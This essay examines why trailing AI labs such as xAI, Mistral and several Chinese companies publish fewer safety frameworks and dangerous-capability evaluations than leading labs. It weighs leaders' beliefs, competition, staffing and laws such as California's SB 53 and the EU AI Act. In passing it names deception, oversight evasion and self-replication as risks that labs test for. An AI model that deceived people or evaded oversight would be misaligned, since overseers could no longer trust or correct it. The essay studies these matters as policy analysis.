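A leader's stated probability of catastrophe is a poor guide to the lab's grade. Musk's estimate is close to Amodei's, but xAI's grade is far below Anthropic's and below that of Meta, whose chief executive sounds less worried. Zhang is the only one of the nine companies' chief executives to have signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition, and his company, Z.ai, has an F. Fifteen current employees of the three leading labs signed it, but none of those labs' leaders did. Zhang's signature may be weak evidence of what he thinks Z.ai should test, because a prohibition would also stop the leading labs, and a lab that is behind has less to lose from one.

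Liang's silence isn't good evidence that he dismisses the risk, because the Chinese government told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, according to a Reuters report that the Future of Life Institute cites. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, did speak at a state-backed conference in 2025. He was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but he described the shock of people losing their jobs. A lab with that concern might study employment and still see no need for a biology evaluation. Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public either.

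Signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI is a simpler measure of belief, and it matches the safety gap better. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed. The institute lists no signatories from Meta, Mistral or the three Chinese labs. xAI is the exception, because two of its co-founders signed. Leaders of the leading labs therefore tend to take extinction risk seriously, but that may not be why those labs test more.

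### Mistral and the case for disbelief

Mensch, who runs Mistral, has dismissed extreme risks for years. In a 2024 interview with the investor Elad Gil, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, he called the debate about existential risk "ill defined" and argued that little scientific evidence supported it. He included in this criticism the claim that language models could help produce biological weapons. In February 2026 he told Le Monde that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

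The institute's reviewers described Mistral as the company most dismissive of frontier risk. They criticized its leaders for playing the subject down instead of explaining how they would control advanced AI.

A chief executive who doesn't think a language model can help anyone make a weapon has no reason to pay biologists to check. He also chooses the managers who decide what to test, so the lab may never discuss a biology evaluation at all. This would explain the lack of a safety framework more easily than the race would. Mensch says there is little evidence of danger. Such disbelief can sustain itself, because a lab that doesn't look for dangerous abilities won't produce evidence of them.

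However, Mensch's stated beliefs don't explain all the missing tests. He considers AI's influence on opinions and votes the biggest near-term risk, so we would expect Mistral to test for it. Such tests would have counted in its favour, because the institute's indicator for dangerous-capability evaluations includes influence operations, but the reviewers found almost nothing to assess. A small staff or a tight budget could explain why tests for both influence and biological weapons are missing, while disbelief in the biological risk explains only the lack of biological tests.

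Mistral also promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It has not published one. Disbelief in the risks could explain why, but Mistral must then have had another reason for making the promise, such as pressure from governments or the wish to appear beside larger companies.

### New leaders at Meta

Meta is a better test case because some of its leaders changed. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI than about deceptive AI. He also said that Meta focused on risks it could already see. The Future of Life Institute describes him and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as the strongest opponents of concerns about existential risk among the leaders of major companies. LeCun left Meta in November 2025.

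By contrast, Alexandr Wang, who had become Meta's chief AI officer earlier that year, had co-written a paper shortly before joining the company warning that superintelligent systems could help rogue actors engineer biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The institute reports that Meta put more emphasis on catastrophic risks after the change of leaders. Meta published its long report on Muse Spark in April 2026.

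The explanation from beliefs predicts that sequence, but Meta had also closed its model's weights, caught up considerably in capability and come closer to new legal deadlines. Zuckerberg remained in charge throughout, and he may have hired Wang for reasons unrelated to safety. Zuckerberg's earlier remarks were also less dismissive than Mensch's. He had agreed in 2024 that it made sense to worry about biological weapons, so Meta may have needed less persuading to test for those than Mistral would.

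### Anthropic before it was a leader

Anthropic was a trailing lab when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4, released six months earlier, still led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The policy tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds and committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published its first such framework that December.

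All three of Amodei's beliefs favoured such a policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, he had warned Congress that July that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two or three years. He thought that testing could give useful warning, and he counted weapons and loss of control as safety concerns. Anthropic shows that a lab can be behind its rivals, with less money than they have, and still commit to testing for severe risks.

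Anthropic is only one case, and its commitment was less demanding at first than it looks, because its models were well below the thresholds that would have forced it to stop. Models of the AI race would also predict less pressure on a lab with no hope of an early victory, though Anthropic was clearly trying to reach the frontier.

Anthropic's later decision to weaken its promises is harder to explain by the founders' estimate of the danger, because Amodei's warnings had become more urgent. In a 2026 essay he gave catastrophe roughly a 25% chance and questioned whether society was mature enough to handle the power that AI would bring. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its binding promise to pause with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not commit to follow alone.

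A change in the second belief could explain this. Amodei may think catastrophe is likely but that one company's pause would do little to prevent it if rivals carried on. If so, competition affected Anthropic by changing its leaders' beliefs about what works, which makes it hard to separate the effects of competition from those of belief. Anthropic kept running and publishing evaluations after it weakened the promise, so founders' fears may influence how much a lab tests more than whether it promises to stop.

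### Musk's warnings and xAI's record

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. The Future of Life Institute also records that he told senators in 2023 there was some chance AI would kill everyone, and that he warned jurors of the same danger in his 2026 case against OpenAI. He presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI when he started it in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

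xAI's behaviour has not matched Musk's warnings. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasts the release with Musk's claim that AI is more "dangerous than nukes". xAI issued a version of its risk management framework on 20 August 2025, about a month after the release, but its safety team had only two or three people for most of that year. In the laboratory experiment that simulated a race, participants' general attitude to risk also did not significantly predict how they played.

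Former employees blame Musk's idea of safety. The anonymous source who accused him of treating safety measures as censorship also said he deliberately pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Employees survived at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants", according to another quotation. If that is accurate, Musk's view would have mattered more there than a chief executive's view does at most companies.

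These accounts all come from The Verge's interviews, so they aren't independent, even though several outlets published them. At least one is also overstated. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a former employee as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", but xAI had published some dangerous-capability tests of Grok 4.1. The employee may have meant the period after most of the safety team had left, or may not have considered those tests serious.

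Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution". According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, he also argued on X that "everyone's job is safety", and that Tesla and SpaceX build the safest cars and rockets without a massive, independent safety department. In the reported reply, he does not address the claim about censorship. His comparison is also weak, because governments crash-test cars and license rocket launches regardless of the manufacturer's views. Making all engineers responsible for safety also doesn't give a lab anyone who can run a biology evaluation.

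Devin Kim describes Musk quite differently in a lawsuit over his dismissal from xAI, which Bloomberg reports he filed in a California state court in June 2026. According to Insurance Journal's account of the complaint, Kim says Musk expected xAI to test its models properly. Kim alleges that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions, rejected the safety mechanisms Kim proposed and then fired him.

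Kim says he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He is suing xAI and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. These are one side's allegations, and Kim has a financial interest in them, as well as a professional interest in the subject as the current president of the Center for AI Safety.

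If Kim is right, Musk's belief in testing did not reach the people doing the work. Ba was in a position to block it, since Fortune (2026) says he led both research and safety. In that case, even a founder's sincere statements would be a poor guide to a lab's behaviour. Google has a milder version of this problem. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, compares AI's risks with climate change, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

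Kim and the former employees could both be partly right. Someone can want a model tested for weapons risks and still consider limits on its jokes, images or political opinions to be censorship. A lab run on that view would do better on dangerous-capability evaluations than on everyday harms. xAI loosely fits this pattern, as it does slightly better on risk assessment than on current harms, where it has an F. The Future of Life Institute also describes xAI as committed to providing military AI "without ideological constraints".

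This reading explains more about xAI than Musk's estimate of the risk of catastrophe does. It is still a guess about his motives, and knowing the grades made it easier to make. His public warnings would also lead people to expect a much better grade than a D-.

### Do beliefs follow commercial position?

Leaders may believe whatever suits their business. A company that is behind benefits if people think extreme risks are exaggerated, because testing and regulation would slow it down. A leading company may benefit from the opposite belief, because it can afford compliance costs that its smaller rivals cannot. Mensch accuses large companies of this, but the charge applies equally to him. Leaders need not be lying, since people more easily accept arguments that favour their own plans.

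One way to check is to compare what leaders said before and after they had a competing product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the longest record among those whose tone clearly changed. The Future of Life Institute gives these examples:

- **2015.** Altman said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and wrote about why people should fear machine intelligence. OpenAI had nothing to sell.
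- **2023.** ChatGPT had been released the previous November. Altman still described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he asked the Senate for federal licensing and outside audits.
- **2025.** He told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He also wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

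Altman became more relaxed about risk, but not as soon as he had a product, so the timing fits competition better. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and licensing would have burdened its rivals at least as much as itself. By 2025 several companies had caught up. But Altman had also seen hundreds of millions of people use AI for two years without a catastrophe, which could have sincerely changed his mind. OpenAI still called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic in November 2025.

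Musk gave much the same warnings before and after he founded xAI, and Amodei's became stronger as Anthropic grew, so neither fits a simple version of the objection. Their warnings could still have been useful to them. Musk gave his courtroom warning in a case against a competitor, and Anthropic's reputation for caution depends partly on AI being dangerous. Mensch's earliest statements in the institute's collection date from 2024, when Mistral was already releasing models. His views from before he co-founded the company in 2023 would be much more informative.

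A leader's statements are stronger evidence of belief when they go against the leader's interests. In 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on AI developers, even though xAI already had a competing model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed the bill. Musk might have hoped that it would slow his rivals more than xAI, but it is at least as plausible that he meant what he said. His support makes it harder to explain xAI's safety record by claiming that he never really feared AI.

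### Safety as a way to win customers and staff

Safety-minded founders may also use safety to attract business customers and researchers worried about risk, particularly when they are behind. In 2023 Anthropic offered the most detailed safety policy while its models trailed the best. Wang openly described the commercial motive in 2026, when he said of Meta's plans for personal AI that people "aren't going to hire us for the job if we're not doing it responsibly".

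A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although they differ little on the largest risks. A lab that tested mainly to impress customers would neglect work that customers don't notice. Even the leading labs show signs of this. None of the nine companies in the index ran a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether AI makes people better at causing harm, on its flagship model there. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Cost and haste could also explain these gaps, because such trials are slow and expensive.

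Anthropic has also accepted some losses for its principles. It gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal may have helped its reputation, but a company interested only in sales would have had good reason to sign.

Founders may publish the same system card whether they believe in safety testing or use it as marketing, so the difference matters most when the two motives conflict. A founder who believes in testing should keep doing it after customers lose interest, and should publish results that make the product look worse. The marketing motive also doesn't explain why trailing labs document and test less. If safety attracts customers and staff, Mistral or xAI could have copied Anthropic's approach when they were behind. They may have judged that Anthropic had already taken that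 part of the market, or that their own customers cared more about price, control of their data or a chatbot with fewer restrictions.

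## Legal duties in the lab's home jurisdiction

A lab whose leaders dismiss severe risks will probably still publish a system card if the law requires one. Companies in many industries disclose what regulators demand and little more. If AI labs do the same, the safety gap comes partly from differences between legal systems, and lawmakers could narrow it by extending the leading labs' duties to other labs.

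The July 2026 AI Safety Index fits this explanation well. All five companies with a published safety framework are American or, like Google DeepMind, owned by an American company, while the four without one are French or Chinese. The Future of Life Institute also reports that the five published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

### American state laws

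California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting computation from any later fine-tuning by the same developer.

Anyone who develops such a model must publish basic facts about each release, such as its intended uses. A large developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also:

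- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year
- publish a justification for any material change to the framework within 30 days
- publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a model, including the results and the part that outside evaluators played
- send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

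The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

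SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A large developer must describe in a framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, then publish the results of the assessments that framework requires, so a lab whose framework requires few tests has few results to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the act doesn't directly require third-party evaluation. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits.

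California's legislature also left many trailing labs out of SB 53 on purpose. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers sought to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They acknowledged that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need another law. For now, SB 53 does not require a small lab whose model is below the computing threshold to publish anything about severe risks.

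New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a much tougher bill than California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that bill's fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and its ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

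A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, adds a requirement for independent audits. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, all three laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

### The European AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million.

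A developer can show that it complies with the act by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations suited to each systemic risk, including open-ended testing, and supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's original list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese lab was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and show in another way that it does.

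European law requires less public disclosure than California's. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 requires developers to post their reports online, while similar duties under the AI Act require disclosure directly to regulators. A European lab could therefore comply with much of the law and still appear to outsiders to have reported nothing.

### China's filing system

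Chinese labs also have extensive legal duties, but most of these do not concern catastrophic risk. The main rules for chatbots are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Other laws cover cybersecurity, data and personal information, and newer rules cover services that imitate human companions and the labelling of AI-generated content.

China's AI rules require a company to file details of its algorithms with the state, assess security before launch, label synthetic content, keep records of where its training data came from and make its models refuse certain requests. Several agencies enforce these rules, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

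| Rules | Main concern | Who receives the documents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from models above 10²⁶ operations | The public, with some confidential reports to the state | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| China's national rules | Content, data and services to the public | Mainly regulators | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover |

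Chinese regulators can also suspend a service, remove it from app stores or revoke a company's licence, and some violations can lead to prison. A Chinese lab therefore risks more by failing a security assessment than an American lab does by violating SB 53.

The technical standards are voluntary in name, but companies find them hard to ignore. GB/T 45654-2025, for example, sets out how to carry out the security assessment that the Interim Measures require. Nobody can fine a company merely for departing from the standard, but regulators use it to judge whether the company has met its binding duties, so most companies follow it.

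None of these binding rules explicitly covers the severe risks in Western safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found no national regulation or standard in China, mandatory or recommended, that does so. The nearest equivalents are weaker:

- **National guidance.** The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* recommends regular safety testing and warns about losing control of knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It creates no legal duties.
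- **A draft standard in Shanghai.** It lists help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities of large models. But its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks.
- **A regulation in Shenzhen.** It requires companies to assess high-risk AI applications in advance, without naming the risks. It does not apply to the main models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which are based elsewhere.

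A lab in Beijing or Hangzhou can spend a lot of time on legally required safety work and still have nothing to publish about biological weapons, because the assessment covers other subjects and the lab gives the results to officials. Its staff may also see little point in writing a voluntary framework for foreign readers when the government is preparing its own standards. The Future of Life Institute suggests that differences in what regulators expect may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments.

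Regulation may have improved the Chinese labs' grades. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". This suggests that the labs got credit for things the state made them do. The institute also describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity", and a company that published only what the law required would be behaving this way.

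National law doesn't explain the differences between Chinese labs, however. Z.ai and Alibaba are subject to the same national rules as DeepSeek but scored almost twice as high overall. Z.ai also published cyber test results for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed the release of the model's weights, although no binding Chinese rule required it to test for cyber dangers.

### xAI before and after the California act

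xAI is a useful test of what a disclosure law adds, because it is a trailing lab that SB 53 covers. The company has had little revenue of its own, but the act also counts the revenue of affiliates, such as the social network X. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, two days before the act took effect, and declares on its first page that it complies with the act.

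Several passages in xAI's document follow the statute closely. xAI copies the act's definition of catastrophic risk. It also names the national and international standards it refers to, the first item on the act's list of required contents. The act also requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. xAI covers this in one sentence, which says it reviews "catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout".

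But xAI's August 2025 framework, published more than five weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, already contained the two numerical limits in its December framework. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. The first limit concerns safeguards and the second concerns honesty, so neither sets a level of dangerous capability at which xAI would have to act.

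xAI's main tests are also older than the act. Its report on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, already used several of the benchmarks in the December framework, including tests of virology, hazardous knowledge and hacking puzzles. It sorted risks into the same three groups: vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and abilities that could be used for harm. The law seems to have added explanations and some governance language, but there is little sign that it added tests.

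xAI may still have written its earlier framework in response to law. It published the framework only weeks after signing the safety chapter of the EU's code, when California's bill was already before the legislature. xAI had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024, so that voluntary promise could have contributed too.

One gap in xAI's testing fits the legal explanation quite well. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention the ability to automate AI research, and xAI gave no data on that ability for Grok 4.1. In the December framework, xAI doesn't promise to test for it and says only that it may report the share of its code written by AI. The leading labs do test their models for this ability, though they would have less reason to if they tested only for the risks in California's definition.

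### How a lab can comply without promising much

SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer for breaking the promises in its own framework. This makes those promises more serious, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove firm ones. xAI writes that if continuing to run a system would make a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". It would be very hard to prove that xAI had broken that promise, because the word "may" also allows it to leave the system running.

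Vague promises are common in other companies' frameworks too. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them between 8% and 34% against its risk-management criteria, and it notes that nobody yet knows exactly what would violate SB 53. A lab could publish a framework that scores 8% and still rank above a lab that publishes nothing if the comparison only counts documents.

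In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies did not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu checked only part of it individually, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The study can't show that legal liability caused the weakening, because competition would give companies the same reason to weaken their commitments.

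xAI was the only developer that published no account at all of its changes, in any of four revisions. The December revision came just before California's duty to justify changes took effect. For any material revision since then, silence would break the law, so xAI's next changes will show whether it responds to a specific legal demand. Anthropic already has a separate compliance framework with an itemised list of changes, and its promise to justify them within 30 days repeats the statute almost word for word. Disclosure law can clearly make a lab produce a document. In this case it added one at a lab that already published more than its rivals.

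Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data, but a compliant document may contain very little. xAI's short statement under that law, added to the end of its safety framework, puts the training data at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (a token is roughly a word or part of one) and names no specific dataset. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally ignore disclosure rules if openness could expose them to more serious liability, for instance under copyright law. A lab might make the same calculation about disclosing a worrying result from a biology test. A $1 million fine is small next to xAI's $250 billion valuation, and much smaller than the damages the lab might owe if the published result later helped prove that it knew of a danger.

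*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can use their published frameworks as a written record if safety claims turn out to be false. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. These legal risks give outsiders more reason to believe what a lab publishes, but they don't make the lab test for more kinds of danger.

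### Safety documents that came before the laws

Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks in 2023, about two years before California passed SB 53. In the act, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". The law was partly a response to differences between developers, as lawmakers complained that not all of them reported enough.

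The leading labs' habits therefore helped shape the law, which weakens the argument that the law created them. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires one, and may gain if its rivals have to catch up. OpenAI opposed the bill, so not all the leading labs saw it that way.

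Companies can also respond to laws they expect. Governments were already discussing AI regulation in 2023, and a lab might have published a voluntary framework to head off stricter rules or shape them. But every large developer, including Meta and Mistral, could see the same debate, and most did not respond as early as Anthropic.

The same difficulty arises within the United States today. SB 53 covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, yet their grades for risk assessment range from C+ to D-. The institute graded xAI on Grok 4.1, which came out before the act took effect, so the D- reflects how much xAI published before the act required it to and is not evidence that the act failed. The leading labs had published far more under the same conditions.

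### Mistral and European enforcement

Mistral's case suggests that home law is not the main influence on how well trailing labs document safety. Mistral is based in the EU, which has the most demanding rules on severe risks, and it signed the code of practice, but it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute headed this finding "European dissonance".

Part of the reply is that the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose fines. Companies often wait to comply with a rule until they can be penalized for breaking it, and a lab with limited money has more reason to wait than a rich one. But Mistral still hadn't kept its Seoul promise when it signed the code, which was its second commitment.

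Mistral may also have given the AI Office documents that the public cannot see. That would explain the missing framework better than any belief of its chief executive, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The leading labs have the same European duties and publish their frameworks anyway. Mistral also had an obvious chance to mention private filings when it responded to its grade, but according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued instead that the index penalizes open-source work and that businesses using open weights can build in the specific controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is a risk. The part of the statement that Axios printed does not mention the law, though Axios may not have printed all of it.

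Another possibility is that Mistral's models are too small for the strictest rules. If training Mistral Large 3 took less than 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk, and might not require Mistral to have a safety framework for it. The law would then help explain the company's silence, but because of the model's size, not Mistral's home country, since a Chinese or American lab selling an equally small model in Europe would have the same exemption.

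The start of enforcement shows little sign of having changed Mistral's public record. Zhu's collection, published in September 2026, covers the frameworks of twelve developers, the same number that SaferAI counted in 2025, when Mistral had none. But Mistral had only a few weeks to respond, and the collection would not include a document sent only to the AI Office. A fine, or a public reply from Mistral to a formal request by the Commission, would be much better evidence.

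### Where a lab is based and where it sells

The AI Act's duties depend on where a company offers its model. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has the same duties as one in Paris. Mistral and Anthropic both sell in Europe, so European law can't explain why Mistral publishes less. The law also doesn't exempt DeepSeek or Alibaba for any model they offer in Europe that poses systemic risk.

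SB 53 doesn't limit its duties to Californian or American companies either. The text published by AGORA defines a frontier developer as any "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a sufficiently large model. Deploying a model means making it available to others, including for copying or modification, so publishing open weights counts. Alibaba's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold. If it trained a Qwen model with more than 10²⁶ operations and offered it in California, the wording would appear to cover it. Z.ai and Mistral are much smaller and may fall below the threshold.

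Enforcing the act abroad would be harder. California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that the state has authority over the foreign developer, and then collect the penalty. Both steps are much easier against a company with offices and customers in California than against one whose only link to the state is a file that Californians can download. Federal law can also override SB 53, so the act's reach depends partly on Congress.

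The EU has a stronger enforcement power, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Such an order would hurt a lab that sells access to a hosted model more than one that has already published the weights. A Chinese developer with few European customers could ignore the order and lose little, whereas the Chinese government could shut down the developer's main business.

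Home law matters most for the Chinese labs, because China doesn't require biological-weapons tests and the governments that do require safety reports have less power over these labs than China does. This explanation doesn't apply to xAI or Mistral, since California can easily enforce its law against xAI and the European Commission can fine Mistral at home.

Labs, including Chinese ones, can do more than their own governments require. Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates all published frameworks after the Seoul summit, though no law like SB 53 in their home countries required it. Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI rated.

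## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Each of the six explanations fits some trailing labs but not others. There are so few labs that almost any way of giving each one its own cause will fit the grades. One such assignment would be a small staff at xAI, disbelief at Mistral and light legal duties at DeepSeek. If each explanation were a yes-or-no trait, a lab could have any of 64 combinations, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies.

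The traits also tend to occur together. The three leading labs all have strong models, closed flagships, chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and legal duties in California. Leading and trailing labs therefore differ in almost all of these traits at once. Researchers can learn more by watching what a single lab does when one of its circumstances changes.

### Causes that act through other causes

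Competition may contribute to the factors in several of the other explanations. It may keep safety staffs small, lead a lab that can't sell the best model to publish its weights to win users, and make the lab's leaders readier to believe that severe risks are exaggerated. Staffing, open release and belief would then be ways the race reduces safety testing and documentation, rather than competing explanations.

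Being behind could also produce the same traits without a race. A lab with weaker models usually earns less, so it can afford fewer specialists and gives up less revenue by publishing its weights. California also deliberately exempted smaller companies behind the frontier from its disclosure law.

A lab's concern for safety may even help it reach the frontier, because founders who take severe risks seriously can attract researchers who share their concern. Anthropic, which published its safety policy while it was still behind, could be an example.

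These possibilities complicate the usual remedy, which is to compare labs that are alike in every other respect. Suppose competition leads one lab to employ 10 evaluators instead of 20, and 10 evaluators can run only half of the tests it needs. A researcher compares it with a lab that has no close competitor but also has 10 evaluators. Both run half of the tests they need, so the researcher wrongly concludes that competition makes no difference. Competition caused the first lab's whole shortfall by reducing its staff, and matching the labs on staff hid that effect.

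Offering a trailing lab free outside testers could show whether it tests less because it can't find evaluators or because competition keeps its evaluation team small. In the first case, the outside testers should add to the work its own staff do. In the second, the lab may accept the help and move its own evaluators to product work, so total testing would hardly rise.

### What each explanation predicts when a lab changes

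The table gives the main prediction of each explanation for six kinds of change. "Testing" means dangerous-capability evaluations and the publication of their results.

| Explanation | Lab catches up | Lab nears a capability threshold | Lab gains money and staff | Lab closes its weights | Lab changes its leader | Lab comes under a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | More testing | No increase if tests would delay release | Little change, since the money goes into speed | No change | Little change while competitors stay the same | Minimum compliance, more if the law binds competitors too |
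| Small safety staff | No change without new hires | No change without new hires | More testing, after a delay for hiring | Little change | No change without new hires | Late or thin reports, heavy use of outside testers |
| Models too weak | More testing only if the models are more dangerous | Sharp increase | No change | Little change | No change | Short reports that the models are below the thresholds |
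| Open weights | No change | No increase, since a bad result would be hard to act on | Little change | More testing and stronger safeguards | No change unless release policy changes | Reports with few safeguards in them |
| Leaders' beliefs | No change | No change if the leader doubts the danger | More staff, but on other subjects | No change | More or less, depending on the new leader | Minimum compliance |
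| Lighter legal duties | No change | No change unless the law sets the threshold | More reporting if the lab passes a legal size limit | No change where the law covers open release | No change | New documents by the deadline |

Each prediction assumes that nothing else changes, which is rarely true. A lab that catches up has usually also built a more dangerous model, so the explanations in the first two columns are hard to tell apart. The best place to test them is a lab whose models improve only as fast as the frontier does. Z.ai roughly fit this description in August 2026, when it reported more cyber tests although its distance from the leaders had barely changed. That favours the weak-model explanation over the race, but it is only one release.

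If a trailing lab gets more money and does more safety work without catching up, that would suggest a staff shortage was holding it back rather than the race. A change in a lab's leadership is informative if its models, release policy and legal duties stay the same, which they did not at Meta. The last column, on legal requirements, is the least useful for ruling out explanations, since a lab will usually comply with a law whatever its earlier motives. Researchers therefore have to look at which safety work the lab does and which it leaves out.

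### What a lab leaves out

If a lab is in a hurry, we would expect it to cut work that delays a launch but keep documents that take little time to write. If it acts only because of a law, we would expect it to publish only what the law lists. If it merely thinks its models are too weak to cause severe harm, we would still expect it to test for ordinary misuse, because a weak model can write abusive messages or give a teenager dangerous advice.

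Even the leading labs have skipped some of the slowest work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran controlled trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts worked on a virology protocol, but none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial of this kind since its system card for GPT-5. A race would produce this pattern, but Anthropic also had a less worrying reason. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already examined, so it may have thought another trial would add little.

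Among the trailing labs, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have published neither a safety framework nor results from dangerous-capability evaluations for the models in the index. Haste explains the missing results better than it explains the missing frameworks.

xAI's reward programme for people who find flaws is a more revealing omission. The company pays from $100 to $20,000 for conventional security flaws but explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety. It already has the programme, the budget and a process for handling reports, and it could add jailbreaks without delaying any launch. A shortage of people to check the extra reports might explain the exclusion. So might Musk's reported view of safety measures as censorship. Competition explains it less well.

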